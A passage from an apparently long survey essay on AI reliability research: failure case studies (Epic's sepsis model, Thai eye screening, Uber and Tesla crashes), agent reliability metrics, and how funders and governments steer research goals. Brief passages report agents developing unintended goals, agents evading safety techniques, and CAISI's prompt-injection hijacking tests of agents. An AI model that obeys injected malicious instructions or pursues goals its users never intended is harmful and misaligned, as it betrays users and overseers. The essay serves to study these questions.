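| Engineering | Poor design; poor implementation; missing safety features | Idaho built a formula for disability benefits after discarding two-thirds of its records as faulty | Product liability, if a working version was possible |
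| After deployment | Changed conditions; deliberate attack; unplanned uses | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches | FTC action over unfair practices, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Communication | False claims; misleading claims | ScaleFactor sold "AI" accounting that human accountants mostly did | FTC action, breach of warranty or, in extreme cases, fraud |

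Changed conditions and deliberate attacks, the main subjects of robustness research, are only two of the ten types. Raji and colleagues drew their cases from a collection of things that had gone wrong, so the cases show how varied the failures are but not how common. The paper's opening claim, that deployed AI systems "often do not work", needs other evidence. The classification is also used outside the fairness and accountability community. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces it in a discussion of risks from general-purpose AI.

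### Real accidents and the 2016 agenda

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three problems from the agenda that Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. They concluded that the official explanation for these cases was seldom a technical malfunction.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes involving cars whose makers were still collecting data on public roads. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. The car had failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was outside a crosswalk. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior and warn them, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that they "rarely did so", and it blamed an inadequate safety culture. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because the system did not distinguish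 the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but didn't, and the NTSB named overreliance on automation among the main causes.

Their example of a negative side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. For scalable oversight, they chose IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so Watson's advice came from official guidelines and journal articles, and it was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe add that Watson did not adapt when a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer in 2018. They imply that this failure contributed to the project's closure, but the report they cite for the closure dates from 2017.

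Amodei and colleagues could reply that they wanted technical design problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately, not an explanation of every accident. They could also object to the cases. Safe exploration concerns systems that try risky actions in order to learn, and nothing in Raji and Dobbe's account suggests that either car was trying out a new manoeuvre. The Netflix case is about privacy, which the 2016 agenda set aside as a separate subject. If Uber's car had recognised the pedestrian, or detected that it couldn't identify what was ahead, the operator's distraction would have mattered less.

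These replies defend the agenda's scope but don't answer a more basic objection. Under the 2016 definition, an accident is harm that departs from what the designer had in mind, so a harm to other people that a company knowingly accepts is not an accident. A technique for carrying out the company's wishes more exactly will not protect anyone from it. The problem in the Uber case was different, because the company had already built the kind of oversight a technical researcher might recommend, but its managers hardly used it.

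### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

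Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, about one for every eight alerts. Staff had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of those 843 cases, about one for every 38 alerts.

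Epic's figure and Michigan's can both be correct. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said they had therefore built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A model that picks up signs of a doctor's suspicion can score well on Epic's test without giving the doctor any new information.

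Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors would need a higher one. This is a fair point about false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account, and a higher threshold would not have caught any of the 67% that the model missed. Epic's better argument was that, if used in real time, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Whether finding these patients justifies 38 alerts for each one depends on how many staff a hospital has to respond.

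Later studies confirmed that the first version of Epic's sepsis model often did worse than advertised. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites. Epic's index for predicting patient deterioration, however, scored about the same in independent tests (0.79) as in Epic's own (0.80). Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

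| Version | Who tested it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic, three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, 2021, one hospital | 0.63 |
| 1 | Patel and colleagues, 11 sites pooled | 0.65 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues, 2026, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic, three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Wong and colleagues, 2026, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |

For version 2, the independent results are consistent with Epic's. But all four health systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so the study doesn't show how the model performs without tuning. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another group at 37, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's setting could catch a very different share of cases. At these settings, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

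The 60% also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30.1% of cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

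Raji and colleagues cite the first version as an example of poor implementation because Epic may not have tested it enough before release. They also write that it discriminated against under-represented groups. The abstract of the 2021 study reports only poor "discrimination" in the statistical sense, meaning that the scores did not separate patients with sepsis from those without it well. The 2026 team checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences apart from those associated with each group's rate of sepsis.

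### Procurement, audit and liability

The 2026 team advises every hospital to test the model on its own patients, which makes the buyer partly responsible for whether it works. Raji and colleagues suggest that buyers write performance requirements into procurement contracts. A useful contract for the sepsis model would have had to specify a minimum AUC, how to identify sepsis, and how long before treatment an alert must arrive. If the contract had specified only a minimum AUC, Epic could have met it using its own definition of sepsis.

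A buyer also needs someone to check the seller's claims. Raji and colleagues recommend internal audits modelled on those in aerospace, but note that companies seldom share the results and are not obliged to. The public learned how the sepsis model performed at Michigan because university researchers chose to study it three years after its release. Singh called for more regulatory oversight and more open-source models, which outsiders can easily test and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless.

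Liability is the least certain of the remedies. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product-liability verdict in the US. Courts were unsure whether software counts as a product, and they usually treated the losses as a matter for contract law. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whom they cite, argues that no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, which makes it hard to say how much testing is reasonable. Raji and colleagues respond that they are concerned with products that fail at their basic function, which a court should have no trouble calling defective.

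The sepsis model suggests that this is too optimistic. By one definition it functioned, but if a patient died after it gave no warning, Epic could blame the hospital's threshold, the hospital could blame Epic's advertised figures, and both could blame the treating doctor.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Projects in AI for social good often run into the same gap between a test result and a working service. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for the result. Google had developed a system that could assess an image within minutes, and in earlier tests its sensitivity (the share of disease it detected) and specificity (the share of healthy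 eyes it cleared) were both above 90%.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, observed work and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to assess. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, and bright rooms keep pupils small and make the photographs worse. The designers had made the system reject doubtful images to avoid wrong diagnoses, which is a sensible precaution by a safety engineer's standards.

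This precaution caused problems in the clinics. Nurses had to retake photographs, and some were frustrated when the system rejected an image they thought they could read themselves. Under the original study rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at a hospital. This could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. The team later changed the rules so that a specialist would review the rejected images before anyone had to travel.

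Accuracy on the images the system accepts is therefore an incomplete measure. Suppose the system detects 90% of the disease in those images but rejects 21% of all images, and disease is equally common among the rejected ones. It then detects about 71% of the disease in the photographs nurses take. The clinic finds the rest only if the patient makes the trip or a specialist looks at the image. The nurses considered a system reliable if it gave most patients a usable answer before they went home.

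The study was small and mainly qualitative, and it did not measure whether screening prevented blindness. It is strong evidence that a system can pass a laboratory test and still disrupt a clinic, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Its findings led to practical improvements, which is a reason to do such fieldwork before a wide release.

### Who decides what is good?

In the Thai clinics, almost everyone agreed that the goal was to prevent blindness. Many other projects lack such agreement. In *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019), Ben Green argued that computer scientists who work for social good rarely define it and assume they will recognise it when they see it. Leaving it undefined may be harmless in a project on eye disease. In policing, however, one person may think that helping officers predict crime is plainly good, while another may think that it strengthens an unjust institution.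 Calling the project "social good" does not resolve this disagreement, and neither does making the predictions more accurate.

Practitioners often reply that people need help now, and that a modest improvement is worth having even if nobody has a full theory of justice. Green answers that one can't tell whether a small step is an improvement without some idea of where it leads. Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Good*, offer a more practical response. They use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a shared list of aims, and recommend clear goals and long partnerships with the organisations that know the problem.

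Partnering with an organization works well when it wants the same thing as the people it serves. A nurse can explain that a patient loses a day's wages when the system rejects an image, and engineers can change the procedure. But partnership works less well when the organization is in dispute with the people its work affects. A police department can specify exactly what it needs from a prediction tool, and a project that meets the specification may still be bad for the people the police stop.

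### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

The sepsis and retinopathy studies each covered one task in particular places. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton wanted measures that would apply to AI agents in general. They divided their four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) into 12 metrics, which they applied to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest model dated from early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

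The models performed 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues discarded the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. They ran each task five times under identical conditions and again with five rewordings of the instructions. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

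Overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, and these gains lagged behind the improvements in accuracy. The details were uneven:

- Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, yet many did worse when someone merely reworded the request.
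- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Their ability to tell their own successes from their failures improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to check.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

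Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. They leave it out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters, but their safety score has the same weakness. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the highest severity of 1, scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks one in 4% of tasks with a severity of 0.25. A buyer would need separate figures for frequency and severity to tell the two agents apart. Another language model judged the violations, which adds a source of error.

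The study by Rabanser and colleagues takes its method and dimensions from the dependability community, but its recommendations are closer to accountability. They propose that organisations require minimum scores before moving an agent from a trial to real use, and that they report and analyse incidents. The study doesn't fit the security framing, because it excludes deliberate attacks, or the fairness framing, because it doesn't examine whether some users get worse service. It also leaves out value alignment, and the researchers warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

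*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) already extends the list, adding recoverability and governability for systems that have memory or act on the outside world. Roughly, these mean whether people can undo what an agent has done and keep control of it. They matter most where nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent with a 90% success rate whose failures nobody can predict. Someone who reviews its output may still find it useful, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

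## How do funders and governments shape the goals of reliability research?

Funders can affect research goals in three ways. They can select people who already share their aims and pay them to do more of the same work. They can also persuade researchers to switch topics, or cause them to relabel work they would have done anyway so that it fits the call for proposals. Suppose a laboratory that improves pedestrian detection in night-time images wins a grant for AI safety. If its members already worried about advanced AI, the funder has selected them. If they move to studying AI agents, they have switched topics. If they continue their existing work and add a paragraph about safety to each paper, they have relabelled it.

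Selection and switching can both increase work on the funder's problem, but relabelling adds none, even though all three produce papers that mention safety and acknowledge the same funder. Similarly, when a government renames an institute, the staff may go on doing what they did before.

### Who has paid for robustness research, and why

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce long-term risk, held a competition for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" rather than just more capable. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million, and Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Nearly 300 teams applied, and FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

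Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark described what such research could include in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). They divided robustness into verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security against manipulation, and control (can people correct a system that turns out to be wrong?). A safety engineer would find most of this familiar. The grant winners proposed similarly varied work. Thomas Dietterich, a long-established machine-learning researcher, proposed to detect anomalous inputs, while Russell proposed to study how machines could learn human values.

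Dewey later worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded a series of academic projects on robustness around 2021. It gave Berkeley $330,000 over three years for David Wagner's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It also gave Tübingen $300,000 for Matthias Hein's work and $590,000 for Wieland Brendel's, and Stanford $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras's, all with the same stated purpose. Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy advises, lists another $320,000 for Robin Jia in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Open Philanthropy gave Santa Cruz $114,000, partly to pay two graduate students in Cihang Xie's laboratory. These six grants total about $1.98 million.

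Open Philanthropy filed all six grants under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". That was the funder's reason for paying, but the researchers may not have shared it. A researcher who wants to stop spammers from evading filters could accept the money and do the same experiments as one who fears that AI could cause human extinction.

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, funded the same subject for a different reason. In 2019 it launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to protect machine learning from deliberate attack. DARPA wanted theoretical foundations, defences that would work against many kinds of attack, and a testbed for judging them in realistic scenarios. The work was to begin with images and move on to video and sound. GARD judged a defence by whether it stopped an enemy's attack, while Open Philanthropy valued resistance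 to attack mainly for what it might teach people about making advanced AI safe.

Open Philanthropy was much more explicit about its motives in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million over five months, about 20 times the total of the six robustness grants. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The call covered 21 research areas, nearly all concerned with language models. It described two worries at length: AI agents of roughly human ability that develop goals their makers never intended, and later systems capable enough to defeat today's safety techniques. Applicants might have to explain how their proposals related to these worries. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list leaned towards areas its own grant evaluators knew well.

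Several of the areas use attacks, but mostly as tests in which one team tries to make an AI system obey a set of rules and another looks for cases where it breaks them. Open Philanthropy (2025) told applicants that, in one of its favourite areas, it cared more about violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them than about whether an adversary can cause violations. It also wanted "competent" violations, in which an agent effectively pursues a goal it should not have. Hallucinations and honest mistakes did not qualify, because Open Philanthropy expected them to become rarer as models became more capable.

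This rule excludes much of what other communities mean by reliability, including incompetent errors such as an agent refunding the wrong amount because it misread a policy. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved more slowly than accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt that such errors will disappear on their own. Open Philanthropy could reply that, even if progress is slow, these errors are less neglected than deliberate deception by an AI system, because companies lose customers when their products make mistakes.

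The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, initially as a £15 million fund with contributions from governments, companies and philanthropists. It offered grants of up to £1 million, and some access to computing power, for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the institute had announced 60 projects in the first round. Researchers sometimes had to plan for the AI system itself as the adversary, as in much of Open Philanthropy's call.

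Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 and said that its mission remained the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Some of this money pays for fieldbuilding activities, such as training and recruiting people, rather than research. Even so, the growth gives one funder's definition of AI safety far more influence than it had in 2021.

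### Two calls from the same agency

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a large share of American university research in computer science. It has run a programme on fairness with Amazon and one on safety with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The two calls are useful to compare because NSF wrote both for the same kinds of applicant. The table compares the fairness call (NSF, 2021) with the safety call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023).

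| | Fairness call, 2021 | Safety call, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned budget | $7.6 million | $20 million over two years |
| Expected awards | 10 to 12 | 9 a year |
| Size of award | $600,000 to $1 million | Up to $1.5 million |
| Goal | Trustworthy AI that people readily accept and use | AI whose safety rests on rigorous evidence |
| Distribution shift | Differences between subgroups of the population | Unfamiliar conditions and rare, extreme events |
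| Evidence required | A strong evaluation plan and use in real systems | A precise account of what "safe" means, the conditions it assumes, and tests of whether it holds |
| Outside the scope | Projects without a computational innovation | Defence against adversaries; safety that comes mainly from better scores on standard measures |

Both calls include distribution shift, so a team with a method for reducing worst-group error could apply to either, but the two proposals would have to be quite different. For the fairness programme, the groups would be people, and the team would explain why unequal errors harm them. For the safety programme, the groups could be weather conditions or types of road, and the team would state a maximum error rate and the circumstances in which it holds.

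The table below applies the rules to some invented projects on pedestrian detection.

| Invented project | NSF fairness | NSF safety | DARPA's GARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend a detector against painted patterns | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| Guarantee a maximum error rate after dark | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Correct a detector that misses more children | Yes | Yes, with a precise safety limit | No |
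| Raise a detector's average accuracy | No | No | No |
| Interview pedestrians about near misses | Only as part of a computational project | Only as part of a technical project | No |

None of these projects would suit Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which was about language models. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was funding robustness research that often used images, but funding for long-term safety has since largely moved away from systems like the pedestrian detector.

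NSF limited its partners' involvement. Amazon had no role in selecting proposals, and employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. The partners could still influence research if they helped NSF decide what research to request. In the safety call, NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the silent failures that researchers should prevent. It also invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models. Both ideas are prominent in the long-term safety community, but the programme description doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and it gives health care, criminal justice and finance as examples of where the systems are used.

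In the fairness call, NSF said the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". This fits Amazon's commercial interest in selling AI, although a public research agency might want the same thing. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, NSF added that framing research around real data and systems would let technology companies apply the results quickly. The call allowed awkward findings, such as proofs that different definitions of fairness conflict. But a researcher who suspected that police should not use a certain system at all would have had to present the project as a contribution to AI that people accept. The lead researcher also needed expertise in computer science, so a lawyer with no technical background could not lead a team.

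Company money was already common in the field. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, found that 15% to 20% of papers with only academic authors named a company in their acknowledgements. Only three of more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

The fairness projects funded through these calls mainly dealt with decisions about people and services that people use. The second group covered hiring, medicine, education, criminal justice and human services, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). A later group of 13, which Amazon Science announced in *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*, included work on making speech recognition more accessible.

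The first safety awards went mostly to researchers who study machines that move or control equipment. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects on subjects such as self-driving cars, home robots and power systems. Only one, at Harvard, had "long term" in its title, and only one, led from UCLA, mentioned preventing bias. The rest look like dependability engineering extended to machine learning. When Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million towards the programme, it filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, as it had the robustness grants. A funder can therefore classify a power-grid project as long-term safety even if the researchers' own department considers it control engineering.

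NSF's ban on adversaries applied more to the purpose of the research than to its methods. In one of the 11 projects, researchers at the University of Virginia planned to train software to invent "adversarial" traffic scenarios, which are rare but realistic situations that make a self-driving car fail. They could use adversarial methods to find potential accidents, but a proposal to protect the car from a saboteur could not have won the grant.

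### Selection, switching and relabelling

Open Philanthropy's early robustness grants seem mainly to have gone to researchers who had already chosen to study robustness. Wagner had published well-known attacks on neural networks with Nicholas Carlini, and Tsipras had helped write the paper by Mądry and colleagues that popularised the worst-case formula. The grants may still have increased the amount of research, since paying for graduate students also trains people who can stay in the field.

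Much of the support for specialised organisations also comes from funders selecting groups that already pursue the goals they favour. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others committed funding to the research organisation FAR.AI in 2025. AI safety research was already FAR.AI's purpose, so the money paid for more of that work.

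Some researchers seem to have switched fields. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy said it had seen many researchers move into safety research over the previous few years and produce impressive work, and it welcomed applicants who had barely thought about the topics. But many of those researchers might have moved without its help, since language models were improving quickly at the same time and companies were hiring people to make them safer. To tell whether grants caused the switch, one would need to know what similar researchers did without grants.

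Researchers can switch topics more easily if they can keep using their existing skills. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems grouped by mathematical field, including logic, probability and geometry, and says that the problems require no experience in AI safety. A probability theorist who accepts would apply familiar mathematics to a new problem. This would be a small but real change of topic, though a reviewer might mistake it for relabelling.

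Relabelling is the hardest of the three to observe because researchers have little reason to admit it. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One doctoral student, whose adviser cared about benchmark scores and reaching human-level AI, planned to work on social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee suggested that studies of how people use computers might appeal more to safety researchers with different wording and stated motivations. These are only two people, and the first was trying to satisfy an adviser, but applicants for funding have the same reason to adapt their language to a funder.

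The labels can also change after the award. When Coefficient Giving gave $412,500 to a team led by two University of Waterloo professors, the university's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) said the team's work could make AI agents "safer and more reliable". A university press office writes for its own audience and would probably use these words for almost any grant about AI agents.

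Funders have tried to exclude relabelled work. NSF doesn't accept projects whose safety gains come mainly from better scores on standard measures, which rules out the easiest kind of relabelling, where a team renames an ordinary accuracy project. Open Philanthropy asks applicants about their motivations, which is less certain to work because it may reward people who write persuasively about risks they don't believe in. Neither funder has published a study comparing applicants' work before and after a grant. Such a study could compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed out, and check whether the winners changed their datasets, methods and tests or only relabelled their work with new titles and introductions. If the two groups already differed before the grants, the funder was selecting people who already worked differently.

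### Evidence from the economics of science

The best causal evidence on switching research topics comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications on particular topics. The calls varied in how much money they offered and how close they were to each scientist's earlier work, so Myers could use data on who applied to estimate how much money it took to draw scientists away from their usual subjects. Even a small change of direction required a substantial amount. He also found that targeted calls may be worth the extra cost, because they attracted more productive scientists.

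Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso examined a different approach in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of specific projects, tolerates early failure and supports its scientists for long periods. Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. The HHMI investigators produced influential papers at a much higher rate and moved into more novel subjects. The institute did not choose its scientists at random, so the comparison can't completely rule out that it picked people who were about to do unusually original work.

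Open Philanthropy has used two styles of grant. Its 2025 call resembled the NIH's targeted calls, although it was open to many kinds of proposal. Three of its robustness grants, those for Tsipras, Brendel and Jia, supported "early-career research" by a named person, which is closer to HHMI's approach. If the medical results carry over, grants to individuals may encourage researchers to explore, but not necessarily in the direction the funder prefers.

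Switching subjects is probably easier in machine learning than in medicine. A biologist who switches may need new equipment, new animals and years of practice with them, while a researcher who moves from image classifiers to language models can reuse much of their code and training. Many made that move after 2020, when they had reasons besides grants. But experiments on the largest models are expensive, and AI companies pay salaries that few universities can match, so a grant may be too small to attract someone who could work at a company. Myers's dollar estimates therefore should not be applied to AI.

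Scientists generally don't change direction easily, so when a small grant seems to have greatly changed what someone works on, there is reason to suspect that they have only relabelled their work. But Myers measured researchers' topics, not their goals, and either can change without the other. Someone may move from images to language models because there are more jobs in language models, and someone who has become worried about extinction may keep working on images. I would be surprised if grants had no effect on researchers' motives, but no study of this kind has measured it.

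### Does technical wording discourage studies of people?

Bo and colleagues argue that when funders describe their programmes in technical terms, they signal which methods they value and discourage researchers who study people from applying. They cite the Alignment Project and an earlier OpenAI grant programme as examples.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from their discussion of the results, not from a quoted interview or a survey question about funding calls. The survey asked how much various obstacles had kept people from doing research with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Technical and sociotechnical researchers rated lack of funding nearly the same, at 2.1 and 2.2, although one might expect the wording of calls to hurt sociotechnical researchers more.

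Cost is a simpler explanation for at least some of the gap. One interviewee lost a major grant and gave up a study of how people interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A funder that rewrote its call to welcome studies of people could still receive few proposals if it offered too little money or time.

The Alignment Project is also an imperfect example, since its research agenda includes cognitive science, partly to understand the mistakes people make when they supervise AI. An interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen promising movement towards funding sociotechnical research. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in studying people, which limits what one can conclude in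 either direction.

A funder could easily run a direct test of whether the wording of a call affects what researchers propose. It could send two versions of the call, with the same budget and rules, to similar university departments and mention interviews and field studies in only one of them. If the departments that received that version submitted more proposals to study people, the wording would be the cause.

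### New names for government institutes

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also said the institute's work "won't change".

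The institute's publications support Kyle on most subjects. In 2024 it was already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, and how easily users could bypass their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers the same subjects. Five months after dropping "safety" from its name, the institute began the Alignment Project, which increased its support for a central concern of the long-term safety community.

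Bias is the exception. A February 2024 progress report from the institute included a case study of bias in the career advice that language models gave to different people. After the change, the government said that bias was not a focus. So for fairness researchers, the announcement described a real change in priorities, while researchers worried about losing control of AI could reasonably regard it as just a new name.

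In June 2025, the US government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department said CAISI would work with companies on voluntary standards, examine demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess AI systems from rival countries.

The US institute also kept testing after it was renamed CAISI. In January 2025, before the change, it published an experiment on hijacking AI agents through prompt injection. Standard attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, but new attacks designed for the model being tested succeeded 81% of the time. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for the same weakness. It reported that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading US models. In January 2026, it asked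 the public for advice on securing AI agents.

CAISI kept the method after its change of name but used it to answer a different question. The earlier experiment was about how to measure an agent's weakness properly. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI tested whether American models were better than Chinese ones, and also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's claims. An engineer could use the results of either study to make agents more robust.

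### Fairness and robustness in US policy

The US government has treated fairness and robustness differently since 2025. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent new instructions to partners of its AI Safety Institute. NIST had previously encouraged them to find and correct discriminatory behaviour related to characteristics such as race, gender and age. In the new instructions, it removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked partners to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

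*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. But it also called for investment in interpretability, control and robustness, and recommended that DARPA lead a programme on them with CAISI and NSF. It said that poor understanding of how advanced AI works makes the technology hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

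Robustness probably stayed in the plan because it fits many purposes. Officials who want dependable weapons can support it without accepting any particular view of discrimination or extinction, and researchers can publish on it without taking sides. The plan is only a statement of intentions, so it doesn't show how much money robustness research has received as a result.

After the call that led to its first ten fairness awards in March 2020, NSF expanded its list of topics, adding inclusivity, social biases and participatory design by 2021. In April 2025 it reversed direction and announced that it would end awards that did not match its new priorities, specifically naming diversity, equity and inclusion, and misinformation. It terminated more than 1,000 grants within weeks, though courts later ordered it to restore some of them.

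It is unclear whether this policy ended the partnership with Amazon. Applications for the 2021 call closed that August and awards lasted up to three years, so most of the projects would have been finished or nearly finished by April 2025. The safety programme's last deadline had also passed, in January 2024. An archived call is therefore poor evidence that the new administration cancelled a programme. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the sums in NSF's lists leave out Amazon's share, so adding them up would understate the total fairness funding.

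The terminations gave researchers a strong reason to relabel their work. In February 2025 Senator Ted Cruz had released a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that Republican staff on his committee had identified partly by keyword and accused of promoting diversity or left-wing ideas. ProPublica later found that the list included a project on treating severe bleeding, apparently because its description contained words such as "victims" and "trauma". Scientists who read such stories may well remove similar words from their next proposals, whatever the topic.

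Researchers can easily describe work on worst-group error without mentioning fairness. A team that wants a detector to miss fewer children can write about "performance across subpopulations" or "robustness to distribution shift" and run the same experiments. A fall in the number of NSF grants that mention fairness would therefore exaggerate the fall in fairness research, at least for technical work. Researchers who interview people about discrimination, however, can't describe their work without naming discrimination.

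## How do venues and peer review shape what researchers say they are aiming at?

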